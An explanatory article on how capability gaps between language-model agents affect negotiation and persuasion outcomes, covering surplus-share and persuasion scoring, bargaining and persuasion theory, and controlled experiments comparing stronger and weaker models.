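# Capability gaps between language model agents in negotiation and persuasion

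## What a capability gap is and how bargaining and persuasion are scored

A capability gap is the difference in general ability between two AI agents that deal with each other. The agents here run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that pursues complex goals with significant autonomy, perceiving its environment, planning, and carrying out tasks with many steps. OpenAI's page on *GPT-6 Astra* lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar among the model's abilities. A model becomes an agent through its scaffold, which is the prompts, memory, tools and checks around it.

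An agent can also negotiate for a person or firm, called its principal. A delegated agent negotiates or trades without the principal approving each step. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees without asking anyone to approve a deal. In two of the four runs, each employee was randomly assigned either the company's frontier model or its smallest one. Other set-ups involve the principal more. In an experiment from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), one player's agent agreed to give up $43 and keep $57, then had to show its user those exact terms and wait for consent.

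Two principals can easily end up with agents of different strength, most obviously because one pays more. Providers usually charge more for more capable models, and they sell better reasoning or faster answers in premium tiers. At the time of the experiments in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), a million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one) cost $1.10 for DeepSeek-V3 and $8 for OpenAI's o3. OpenAI also bills o3's hidden reasoning as output. Regulation, missing infrastructure or a provider's own rules can make a model unavailable at any price. A firm that built its agent on an older model and never replaced it may also face a counterpart whose model is a generation newer.

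An agent's strength also has several parts. Sharp and colleagues list core intelligence, speed, reliability, tool use and disposition, and note that these need not vary together. An aggressive disposition can help in a negotiation but do harm in customer service. Whether the generally more capable agent also bargains better therefore has to be measured, using separate scores for bargaining and general ability.

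### Reservation prices and surplus

Suppose a seller will take no less than $40 for a lamp and a buyer will pay no more than $60. These limits are their reservation prices, and neither side knows the other's. Any price between them leaves both better off than no deal. The surplus, the total gain from the deal, is the buyer's limit minus the seller's, here $20. If they settle at $55, the seller gains $15 and the buyer $5, so the seller's surplus share is 75%.

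If the seller's limit is s, the buyer's limit is b and the price is p, the seller's share is (p − s) / (b − s) and the buyer's is (b − p) / (b − s). The two shares always add up to one. At $38 the seller would be worse off than with no sale, which makes the deal an individually irrational contract. Agents do sign such contracts, and test designers deliberately check for this. In roughly a third of the scenarios that Bergemann and colleagues generate, the buyer's limit is below the seller's, so the only sensible result is no deal.

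An outside option is what a party gets by walking away. Many experiments set it at zero. If the lamp's owner already has a firm offer of $48 from a neighbour, the owner's limit rises to $48, the surplus shrinks to $12, and the same $55 price gives the seller $7 of it, or 58%. In theory, a good outside option gives a party leverage. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied both sides' alternatives and time pressure and found that models largely ignored them. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more when they were in the stronger position.

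Surplus share measures how two parties divide a gain, but not how much gain they created. In the sale of one lamp, the parties create surplus by closing a deal whenever one could benefit both. Creating surplus is harder when a contract has more terms. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity and a total payment, and a badly chosen quantity shrinks the surplus whatever the payment. The paper defines efficiency as the percentage of the best possible surplus that the pair realises, regardless of how they split it. Pairs of flagship models reached 98.9% and pairs of baseline models 91.0%.

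Models can rank differently depending on the score used. On *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest agreement rate, 99.9%, but the lowest surplus score of any agent that closed at least 97% of its deals (0.522, against 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6). Penalising delay can also separate models that otherwise tie. In Liang and Xu's experiments, Qwen3-Max and Gemini-2.5-Flash both realised 98.7% of the possible surplus. With a penalty for each extra round, Qwen3-Max fell to 50.8% and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which took fewer rounds, fell to 79.3%. Because a round between language models takes seconds, Liang and Xu treat the penalty as a stress test and do not claim that it measures the real loss from waiting.

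Surplus share counts only completed deals, so an agent can raise its average by walking away from every hard case. Bergemann and colleagues correct for this by multiplying surplus share by deal rate. As a buyer, Gemini-2.5-Flash kept 24.3% of the surplus and closed 86.4% of the available deals, for a score of 21.0%. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, instead measure the discount from the retail price. If the lamp retailed at $80, its buyer would get a 31% discount but keep only a quarter of the surplus.

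### Scoring persuasion and debate

Persuasion doesn't produce a price that can be scored, so the simplest measure is to ask the target, the agent whose belief or decision is at stake, for its view before and after the persuader speaks. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, use a scale from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support) and divide the change by the largest change possible in that direction. A move from 2 to 4 covers two of the three possible steps up and scores 0.67, while a move from 2 to 1 covers the only possible step down and scores −1. A model's average score as persuader is its effectiveness, and its average as target is its susceptibility. A model might report agreement just to be agreeable, but Bozdag and colleagues found that these self-reports were consistent with multiple-choice tests and with human annotators' judgements.

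Other studies score what the target does. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) put models in morally ambiguous scenarios and counted how often a target switched its chosen action. Money-request games count the dollars a target gives up. In the version in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026), one agent, the requester, asks for money, and the other, the holder, has $100 and instructions to part with as little of it as possible. A third model reads each of the holder's replies twice and records any sum explicitly promised, then reads the reply once more if the two readings disagree. The score is the share of the $100 that the requester gets.

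Different methods of scoring persuasion often rank the same models differently. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published methods and ran them on the same fifteen models. Across the eight methods that gave stable results, the average rank correlation between methods was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Among the five frontier models, it was 0.00.

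A persuasion score mixes ability with willingness. When asked to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6-Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs where it argued as asked, it persuaded the target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. Claude-Fable-5.1 refused every round of a game in which the persuader must trick its target into saying a codeword. A stronger model can therefore score lower on persuasion because it declined to try, and an experiment that ignores refusals will mismeasure the capability gap.

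In a debate, two models argue opposite sides and a third party, the judge, picks the winner, so a debater can win without persuading its opponent. This adds a second capability gap, between the debaters and the judge. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) used seven judges to score tournaments among the same four debaters. Six produced the same ranking, while the weakest, Mistral 7B, could not tell the debaters apart.

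Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one adviser. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that GPT-4o judged better with a strong adviser and worse with a weak one, while the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B responded similarly to both. Both judges were steadier when they heard two opposing debaters. The benefit of a second speaker also depends on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reused the speeches from debates over programming problems with a judge as large as the debaters, and debate's lead over consultancy shrank to 0.033 on an accuracy-type score from 0 to 1.

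### Measuring the gap

Parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model, gives the cleanest measure of a capability gap when both models come from one family, because the company and, broadly, the training recipe are the same. Zhu and colleagues had six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, bargain with one another and found that larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. But comparing models by size confounds bargaining skill with more basic competence, since a very small model may lose money because it cannot do the arithmetic or follow its instructions. Parameter count is also useless for comparing much of the frontier, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not disclose the size of their leading models, and many open ones are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters on any given token.

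A gap in tier, between one provider's flagship and budget models, is closer to the choice a customer faces. But a cheaper model often differs in more than strength. Liang and Xu's three baseline models were all a generation older than the rest, and two of them, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, could not reason at length before answering. Those two produced individually irrational contracts in 36.2% and 20.0% of their negotiations, compared with 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which can reason. Much of the apparent effect of tier may come from reasoning or age, and the data cannot separate the explanations because the two models without reasoning were also the oldest.

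A general benchmark score allows comparison of models from different companies. Dementaviciute and colleagues averaged scores from a test of knowledge and reasoning and a test of instruction-following, then correlated the average with results from each persuasion method. The correlation was 0.90 for shifting opinions on subjective claims, −0.04 for the money a model took while playing a con artist, and −0.57 for arguing false claims, which more capable models declined to do more often. In bargaining, the comparison is confounded by tendencies that one company's models share regardless of capability, which may be called a provider profile. When Alibaba's Qwen models bargained against themselves, the results favoured the buyer. The Qwen flagship, a highly capable model, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' flagships.

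The last option is a head-to-head rating, which turns wins and losses against many opponents into one number, as in chess. It is the closest measure of bargaining performance, but a rating built from bargaining results cannot explain those results. It also depends on which opponents were in the pool, which is why Dementaviciute and colleagues left arena-style tournaments out of their comparison. Finally, a single rating combines roles that may call for different skills; Sadab and colleagues compute separate ratings for requesters and holders.

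### Self-play, cross-play and swapped roles

In self-play, both sides run on the same model, so the capability gap is zero and an uneven split must come from the roles, the rules or the way that model plays each side. In Bergemann and colleagues' setup, the seller always posts the first price, which is itself an advantage. DeepSeek-V3 still split the surplus almost evenly in self-play, with 48.5% going to the buyer and 51.5% to the seller, but the seller got 67.7% when o3 played itself.

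Cross-play puts different models on the two sides, and its results do not follow from self-play results. They came close to doing so in a cooperative card game, where *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) mixed a stronger model into teams of a weaker one and got scores between the two models' self-play scores. In bargaining, by contrast, Gemini-3-Pro split the surplus nearly evenly against itself but was the strongest of Liang and Xu's three flagship models against the others. Its aggressive opening offers had cancelled out in self-play because both sides made them.

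A single cross-play pairing doesn't show whether the result reflects the models' strength or their roles. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it kept 64.8% of the surplus. With the roles swapped, GPT-5-mini kept 47.7% as the seller. If the effects of role and strength are additive, a seller facing an equally strong buyer would keep the average of the two figures, about 56%, and the stronger model would gain half the difference, about 8.5 points, in either role.

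The addition is only approximate. It implies that the seller should also get 56% when each model plays itself, but the measured figures were 62% for GPT-5.2 and 58% for GPT-5-mini. Some models are also much better in one role than in the other, in which case no single number describes the gap. Swapping roles does not remove the effect of provider profiles, so pairs from one family, like this one, show the gap most clearly.

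In a round robin, every model plays every other in both roles, which extends the role swap to a whole field of models. Bergemann and colleagues ran all 25 buyer–seller pairings of five models, including self-play, over the same 600 listings, so no model got easier goods. o3 kept 77.0% of the surplus as a seller and 47.2% as a buyer. The seller share alone would exaggerate its advantage, since sellers did well in nearly every pairing. The buyer share is under half, but no other model did better as a buyer. The same comparison across models helps in money-request games. A holder that gives away $60 may have met a skilled requester or may give money to anyone, and only its games against the other requesters can show which.

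## What bargaining and persuasion theory predicts for unequal agents

Theories of bargaining and persuasion usually assume that both parties reason perfectly. They are a useful baseline for unequal agents because they show which advantages one side would have even if nobody made a mistake. These advantages include patience and private information but mostly not greater intelligence, so the theory helps narrow down where a stronger model's gains could come from.

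### Splitting a surplus by alternating offers

In the standard model of bargaining, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved in 1982, two players take turns proposing how to split a surplus until one accepts the other's offer. Both lose by waiting. A player's discount factor is how much a dollar arriving one round later is worth now, so a player with a discount factor of 0.9 loses a tenth of any gain by waiting a round.

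In the simplest bargaining game, the first player makes a single offer, and the second accepts it or gets nothing. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) show in *Modeling Bargaining* that the first player keeps the whole surplus, provided the second cares only about money. Osborne (2018), in *Microeconomic Theory II, module 1, Lecture 8*, adds one counteroffer. The second player can now reject the first offer and demand everything in the last round. That is worth d2 now, where d2 is the second player's discount factor, so the first player has to offer d2 and keeps 1 − d2.

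Rubinstein's game has no last round, but the same comparison works in both directions. Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing, and y the share that player 1 gets when player 2 proposes. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other indifferent between accepting and waiting:

1 − x = d2(1 − y)

y = d1·x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2). The players agree in the first round, and Osborne and Rubinstein prove that no other split is possible if both respond optimally at every point in the game.

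With discount factors of 0.9 for the proposer and 0.7 for the other side, the proposer keeps 0.3/0.37, or about 81%. If the values are swapped, the proposer keeps 0.1/0.37, or about 27%, which leaves 73% for the more patient player. Making the first offer therefore adds only about eight points to the patient player's share. When both players have discount factors of 0.9, the proposer gets about 53%.

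The outcome depends on how much each player loses by waiting, and the formula has no term for intelligence. The model assumes that both players find the best strategy and know each other's discount factors, so extra reasoning ability gives neither an advantage.

The rules of bargaining also affect the outcome. If only one player may make offers and both dislike delay, the player making offers gets the whole surplus, however impatient that player is. A modest outside option may have no effect. In the lamp sale, with limits of $40 and $60, two equally patient players would settle near $50. The neighbour's offer of $48 would not raise the price, because the owner would never prefer it to bargaining. Ignoring an outside option, as the models in *LLM Rationalis?* largely did, is therefore not always a mistake.

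People do not bargain quite as the theory predicts. Osborne and Rubinstein note that many one-offer experiments end near an even split or a two-thirds to one-third split, partly because people reject offers that insult them. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave human players unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness shaped the results along with rationality. Language models learn from human writing and may have similar habits, so an even split between two of them could reflect a fairness norm rather than equal skill.

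### When neither side knows the other's limit

The players in Rubinstein's model know everything relevant about each other. But in most negotiations, neither side knows the other's reservation price, and each can gain by misstating its own.

One response is screening, in which the uninformed side makes an offer that different kinds of counterpart will answer differently. Suppose an item is worth nothing to its seller and either $7 or $3 to the buyer, with equal probability. A price of $7 earns $3.50 on average and a price of $3 earns $3, so the seller asks for $7 and loses half the possible sales. Manea and Maskin (2020) point out that the average surplus can rise when the buyer values the item less. If the higher valuation were $5 instead of $7, the seller would earn more by charging $3 and selling at either valuation, and the average surplus would rise from $3.50 to $4.

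The informed side can also signal that its claim is true by doing something that would not be worthwhile if the claim were false. Suppose the lamp's seller asks $44 and will come down to $43 in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.9, a buyer whose limit is $60 should accept now, because gaining $16 now is better than gaining $17 next round (0.9 × $17 = $15.30). A buyer whose limit is $45 should wait, because gaining $2 next round (0.9 × $2 = $1.80) is better than gaining $1 now. Waiting is therefore better evidence of a low limit than claiming to have one.

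Screening and signalling both waste some of the surplus, and no set of rules can avoid this entirely. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation and may refuse to take part. They proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale every time the buyer values the item more, unless an outsider puts in money. The buyer gains by understating its valuation and the seller by overstating its own. To remove this incentive, a procedure would have to give each side at least as much as it could gain by lying, and the surplus is too small to cover both.

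Their main example assumes that each side's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere in a fixed range. If that range is $0 to $100, even the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least $25. A simple game achieves this. Both sides name a price simultaneously, and if the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a seller with limit s asks for two-thirds of s plus $25, and a buyer with limit b bids two-thirds of b plus $8.33. The lamp's owner would ask for $51.67 and its buyer would bid $48.33, so they would miss a deal worth $20. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail this way, but they are the least valuable ones and account for only about 16% of the possible gains.

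The theorem applies when the gains from trade are uncertain (Figueroa, 2026, *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*). If both sides know that a price of $50 suits them, they can trade at that price. The result also depends on how the parties value money. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) shows that fully efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are risk-averse enough.

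A missed deal is therefore not always evidence of a weak agent. Two agents that honestly announced their limits could make every worthwhile trade, while two better strategists would miss some, so upgrading both sides could reduce the total surplus. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reports a similar loss. After a small model, Qwen3-8B, was trained to maximise its own profit on both sides of a sale, the trained agents realised less total surplus than the untrained ones. In that experiment a worthwhile deal always existed and both agents could know it, so the theorem did not make the loss unavoidable.

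### Persuading a target who knows your strategy

A persuader can influence even a target who reasons perfectly and knows what the persuader is doing. In the standard example, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge wants to get the verdict right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the result honestly.

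With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because innocence is more likely. With a perfectly accurate one, she convicts only the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, and by assumption the judge convicts when the odds are even. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

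The judge puts the probability of guilt at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in the other 40, so her average belief is still 30%. The prosecutor cannot raise that average if she reasons correctly. He gains because her belief in the 60 cases is just high enough for her to convict, and a higher belief in those cases would have meant fewer convictions.

Listening has not made the judge worse off either. She would be right in 70 cases if she ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone, and she is also right in 70 if she follows it, counting the 40 people she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts. More generally, a rational target can always ignore a message and do what it would have done anyway, so it changes course only when it expects to do at least as well. This protects the judge on average, but she still convicts 30 innocent people.

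The protection disappears if she misunderstands the prosecutor's strategy. If she believes that the investigation never incriminates an innocent person, the prosecutor could choose one that incriminates everybody. She would then convict all 100 defendants and be right 30 times instead of 70.

A persuader also needs to understand the target. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, considers a new prosecutor who knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants but not how many defendants are guilty. If earlier prosecutors had all used the optimal strategy, half of those convicted would be guilty and none of those acquitted, so the true rate of guilt would be 20%. If the new prosecutor assumed 30% and incriminated three-sevenths of the innocent, only 37% of the incriminated defendants would be guilty, and a judge who knew the true rate would convict nobody. A persuader who misjudges the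 target can therefore fail completely, which leaves room for a more capable one to do better. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, use Kamenica and Gentzkow's framework to compare models as persuaders.

### Sending someone else to bargain

A principal can sometimes do better by sending an agent whose preferences or commitments differ from its own. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. Refusing to pay more may not convince the seller, but the buyer could make a binding bet with a third party and forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

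An agent can do the same job as the bet. It can have instructions that it cannot change and that the other side can see, such as a board's authorisation to spend at most $16,000, or it can have its own incentives. Schelling's example of the second is an insurance company, whose threat to go to court is more believable than a driver's because the company has a reputation to protect in later claims.

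Under Rubinstein's formula, if both principals have a discount factor of 0.7, the one who proposes first gets 59% of the surplus. If that principal sends an agent that bargains as though its discount factor were 0.9, the share rises to 81%. Agreement still comes in the first round, so the principal gets the larger share without waiting longer. With a language model, this change takes one line of a prompt. In Liang and Xu's experiments, prompted patience affected the split more than any other factor they varied.

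The tactic works only if the other side knows about the commitment. Liang and Xu told each agent both discount factors, but a real counterpart normally can't read an agent's prompt, and a hidden limit may do nothing except lose the principal deals. The two sides' commitments can also conflict. If the seller has already bound itself to a minimum of $19,000, there is no sale. The seller might also pay the third party to cancel the bet, which would release the buyer from its commitment.

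Commitment can also shift the advantage from the player who makes the first offer to the player who receives it. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), both players can visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. The advantage shifts as that cost approaches zero and the number of rounds grows. With discount factors of 0.9, commitment lowers the first proposer's share from about 53% to 47%.

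A delegated agent may not serve its principal well if their aims differ. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* studies a seller who must write one contract that both motivates an intermediary and puts pressure on the buyer.

Schelling thought that intelligence and skill in debate are not generally advantages in bargaining and are often disadvantages. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as someone who really is stubborn. By the same logic, a simple program that cannot offer more than its limit may get a better price than a capable model that is open to argument.

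### How a capability gap can affect the result

If perfect reasoners gain nothing from extra ability, a capability gap can matter only when at least one agent does something badly. Several failures could produce the same disappointing price, but their effects should differ when an experimenter changes the conditions.

The simplest reason an agent would sign an individually irrational contract, one that leaves it worse off than no deal, is bad arithmetic. An agent that miscalculates will sometimes sign such contracts against any opponent, including a copy of itself. The losses should grow as contracts get more complicated and mostly disappear if a program checks each deal against the agent's limit.

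An agent may also calculate correctly but draw the wrong conclusions about its opponent, for example by failing to notice that shrinking concessions mean a limit is near. Giving such an agent the right conclusions should improve its deals. *TERMS-Bench* tests this by running each negotiation under three conditions. In the first, the agent has only the opponent's offers and messages. In the second, it also gets the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would infer from them. In the third, it learns the opponent's actual limit, urgency and bargaining stance. Any improvement from the first condition to the second measures the effect of bad inference, and any further improvement in the third measures the effect of uncertainty that no reasoner could have removed. If the agent even then falls short of the best possible strategy, it is failing to use what it knows.

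In theory, an agent that knows the other side's limit should take most of the surplus from one that knows only a range. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this by having five models bargain against themselves, and the uninformed side did better in all five. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an uninformed buyer kept 70% of the surplus and an uninformed seller 68%. In about two-thirds of negotiations, the uninformed agent opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit, while the informed agent opened less aggressively and conceded more.

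This could be anchoring, in which an opening number pulls the final price towards itself even when it carries no information. An experimenter can test for this by choosing the opponent's opening offer at random and telling the agent so. A rational agent would ignore the offer, so a final price that still shifts towards it would be evidence of anchoring.

Weak commitment could produce the same soft concessions. An agent with this problem knows a good price but gives it up under pressure, so it should concede more the longer the opponent repeats a demand, even without new arguments or information. A fixed price limit, enforced by software outside the model, should prevent deals worse than the limit. The limit should also improve the agent's deals if the opponent can see it. Correcting the agent's beliefs about the opponent should make little difference.

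Agents can also lose money by revealing their own limits. If disclosure causes the loss, an opponent's offers should move towards the limit as soon as the agent reveals it, and the loss should disappear if the agent can send only numbers while the opponent can still write freely. Warnings may not prevent leaks. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of how well agents keep secrets while negotiating, telling agents which facts were sensitive lowered the leakage rate by only 4.1% for Claude-4.1-Opus and 5.4% for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

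Finally, an agent may fail to discount what a motivated speaker says, as the judge did when she took the prosecutor's investigation for an impartial one. Such an agent believes its opponent as readily as a neutral source, so on average it will do worse than if its opponent had said nothing. This cannot happen to a rational target who knows the speaker's strategy. Believing false claims does not always lose an agent money, though. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments, a judge model rated the informed agents' claims about their limits as roughly "misleading but technically true" and the uninformed agents as mildly credulous, yet the uninformed agents got the better deals.

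## Controlled bargaining experiments between stronger and weaker models

### Early tests in 2023 and 2024

The first experiments on bargaining between different language models used models from 2023, and their results conflicted on whether the stronger model wins. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had models negotiate matters such as a rental agreement between a landlord and a tenant. Each agent had a private table of the points each possible outcome was worth to it, and both scored zero if they failed to agree within ten rounds. Every model played both sides and both starting positions.

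GPT-4 was the most powerful model that Davidson and colleagues tested and followed instructions best, but GPT-3.5 was the strongest negotiator overall. When two models agreed on how to divide a single fixed prize, GPT-3.5 kept an average of 61% and GPT-4 only 46%. GPT-4 was better at finding shared interests. In self-play on issues where both sides wanted the same thing, its agreements achieved 99% of the possible payoff, but it reached agreement in only 58% of those games. Its self-play negotiations lasted an average of 9.6 of the ten permitted rounds, so many probably ran out of time. GPT-4's ranking is also less certain than the others' because its price limited the researchers to about 15 runs per result, compared with at least 25 for the other models.

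*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) reports a different ranking, using a test platform called NegotiationArena. Every ordered pair of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 played 60 negotiations in each of three games, and GPT-4 did best overall. In one game, a sale with the same limits as the lamp (40 for the seller and 60 for the buyer), GPT-4 bought at an average price of 41, which gave it about 95% of the surplus. As sellers, however, all the models got similar prices. In a game about trading two resources, moving second mattered more than which model was playing. In decisive games between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, GPT-4 won 76% when it moved second, and Claude 2.1 won 72% when it moved second.

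These tests partly measured whether a model understood the rules. In a fifth of its sales games, GPT-3.5 mistook its production cost of 40 for the price it was supposed to get. Such mistakes could also hurt the opponent. In a game about splitting $100, GPT-4 offered a fair split and GPT-3.5 answered with an impossible trade. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice but eventually offered most of its money, and GPT-3.5 accepted.

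### Haggling over consumer goods

Zhu and colleagues tested newer models on bargaining between a buyer and a seller. They collected the retail prices of 100 real products (cars, electronic devices and real estate) and had GPT-4o estimate each one's wholesale cost. A Toyota Camry, for example, had a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller saw the wholesale cost.

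The buyer's prompt set a budget and told the agent to seek the lowest possible price, reject anything above the budget, and not reveal the budget unnecessarily. The seller's prompt told the agent to seek the highest possible price and not to sell below cost. The buyer opened, and the two could talk for up to 30 rounds. GPT-4o extracted each price offer and judged whether the buyer had accepted. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba played both roles against each other and against themselves. They bargained over 50 of the products at five budget levels, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, where no deal could satisfy both prompts.

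The main measure, the price reduction rate, is the discount from the retail price. Good buyers raise it and good sellers keep it low. OpenAI's o3 did best on this measure in both roles, followed by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and GPT-3.5 did worst in both. The sellers ranked differently on total profit because o3 closed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 earned the most, with 13.3 times GPT-3.5's profit, and DeepSeek-R1 earned 12 times GPT-3.5's profit.

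The choice of seller made much more difference than the choice of buyer. With GPT-3.5 selling, the best and worst buyers got discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart. With GPT-3.5 buying, the gap between the best and worst sellers was 14.9 points. A second comparison, limited to 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, shows the same pattern with a strong opponent:

| Agent facing DeepSeek-R1 | Discount it gets as buyer | Discount it gives as seller |
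|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.99% | 17.35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.14% | 13.09% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.08% | 11.27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (self-play) | 6.11% | 6.11% |

The asymmetry may come largely from where strong agents settle, rather than from any greater skill needed to sell. Two strong agents settled only 6.11% below the retail price, so a weaker buyer that paid full price would have lost only 6.11 percentage points. A weaker seller could drop to the wholesale cost, which for the Camry is 20% below retail. In NegotiationArena, where GPT-4 pushed prices down almost to the seller's limit, models differed as buyers but performed similarly as sellers.

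Zhu and colleagues also express the gap in money. With DeepSeek-R1 as the buyer, the three weaker sellers took in 6.9% to 14.1% less than a DeepSeek-R1 seller did. The weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more. These are percentages of the price, and a seller's profit can change by much more. On a Camry, a 6.11% discount leaves the seller a profit of 13.9% of the retail price, while GPT-3.5's average discount of 17.35% would leave 2.65%, about four-fifths less.

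Weaker agents also broke their principals' explicit limits more often. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of negotiations as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller, compared with 6.3% and 5.8% for GPT-3.5 and 0.5% and 0.9% for DeepSeek-V3. The pattern did not always hold, since o3 exceeded its budget in 2.7% of negotiations and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini did so in only 0.4%. Buyers overspent only when their budget was below the retail price, so the risk fell entirely on the principals with the least money.

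Buyer agents with generous budgets tended to accept any price within the budget, and the average discount was almost nine points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Some buyers paid more than the retail price. Typically the seller asked about the budget, the buyer revealed it, and the seller raised its price towards that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid like this. Weak buyers with small budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, often kept asking for further discounts after the seller had named its lowest price, until the 30 rounds ran out.

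Bargaining results in this experiment correlated strongly with general ability. Zhu and colleagues combined each model's discounts and profits into one score, which correlated at 0.93 with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.87 with a mathematics test, 0.80 with a science test and 0.53 with parameter count. These correlations come from at most nine models, and the weakest was also the oldest, so the effect of ability can't be distinguished from that of age.

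### Creating value

Haggling over one item mostly tests how agents divide a surplus. In Liang and Xu's supply contract, the quantity they agree on also changes the size of the surplus. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and unsold units are worth nothing. The two negotiate a quantity and a total payment over at most ten rounds. The best order is 80 units when demand is high, for a surplus of about $2,161, and 40 units when it is low, for a surplus of about $961.

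Both agents' prompts contained the profit formulas, the odds of each demand level, both sides' discount factors and an instruction never to accept a loss, but no suggested strategy. Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly after every offer. In equilibrium, the parties realise almost all of the surplus in an average of 1.25 rounds, whereas the models realised 95.4% of it in 2.98 rounds.

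Of the 9,840 negotiations, 1,440 paired flagship models from different providers, and only 480 paired a stronger tier with a weaker one. Nearly everything else was self-play, including the 2,160 negotiations behind this table:

| Model | Provider and tier | Efficiency | Individually irrational contracts | Buyer's surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI flagship | 98.2% | 0% | 37.9% |
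| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI mid-tier | 94.0% | 0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI baseline | 84.6% | 36.2% | 39.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Google flagship | 99.8% | 0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Google mid-tier | 99.1% | 0% | 51.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Google baseline | 98.7% | 2.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba flagship | 98.7% | 0% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba mid-tier | 96.1% | 1.7% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Alibaba baseline | 89.8% | 20.0% | 52.7% |

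Baseline models averaged 91.0% efficiency, mid-tier models 96.4% and flagships 98.9%. Individually irrational contracts made up 19.2% of the baseline models' agreements, 0.6% of the mid-tier models' and none of the flagships'. Nearly all of these contracts came from the two models without extended reasoning. Gemini-2.5-Flash was as efficient as the flagships, so extra ability added little value once a model could do the calculation.

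The irrational contracts mostly resulted from failures of arithmetic or checking. In one, a buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units and said the price left it a small profit. Its expected revenue was $2,160.63, so it stood to lose about $239. In another, a seller asked $900 for 45 units that cost $1,350 to make and told the buyer that the price covered its costs. Buyers made 109 of the 138 errors, probably because they had to estimate revenue under uncertain demand, while sellers only had to multiply. Checking each deal's profit automatically would catch both kinds of error.

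About 63% of the lost surplus came from deals that were profitable but set a poor quantity, 24% from failed negotiations and 12% from irrational contracts. Flagship models took 3.25 rounds to agree and baseline models took 2.75, which suggests that the flagship models used the extra rounds to improve the contract.

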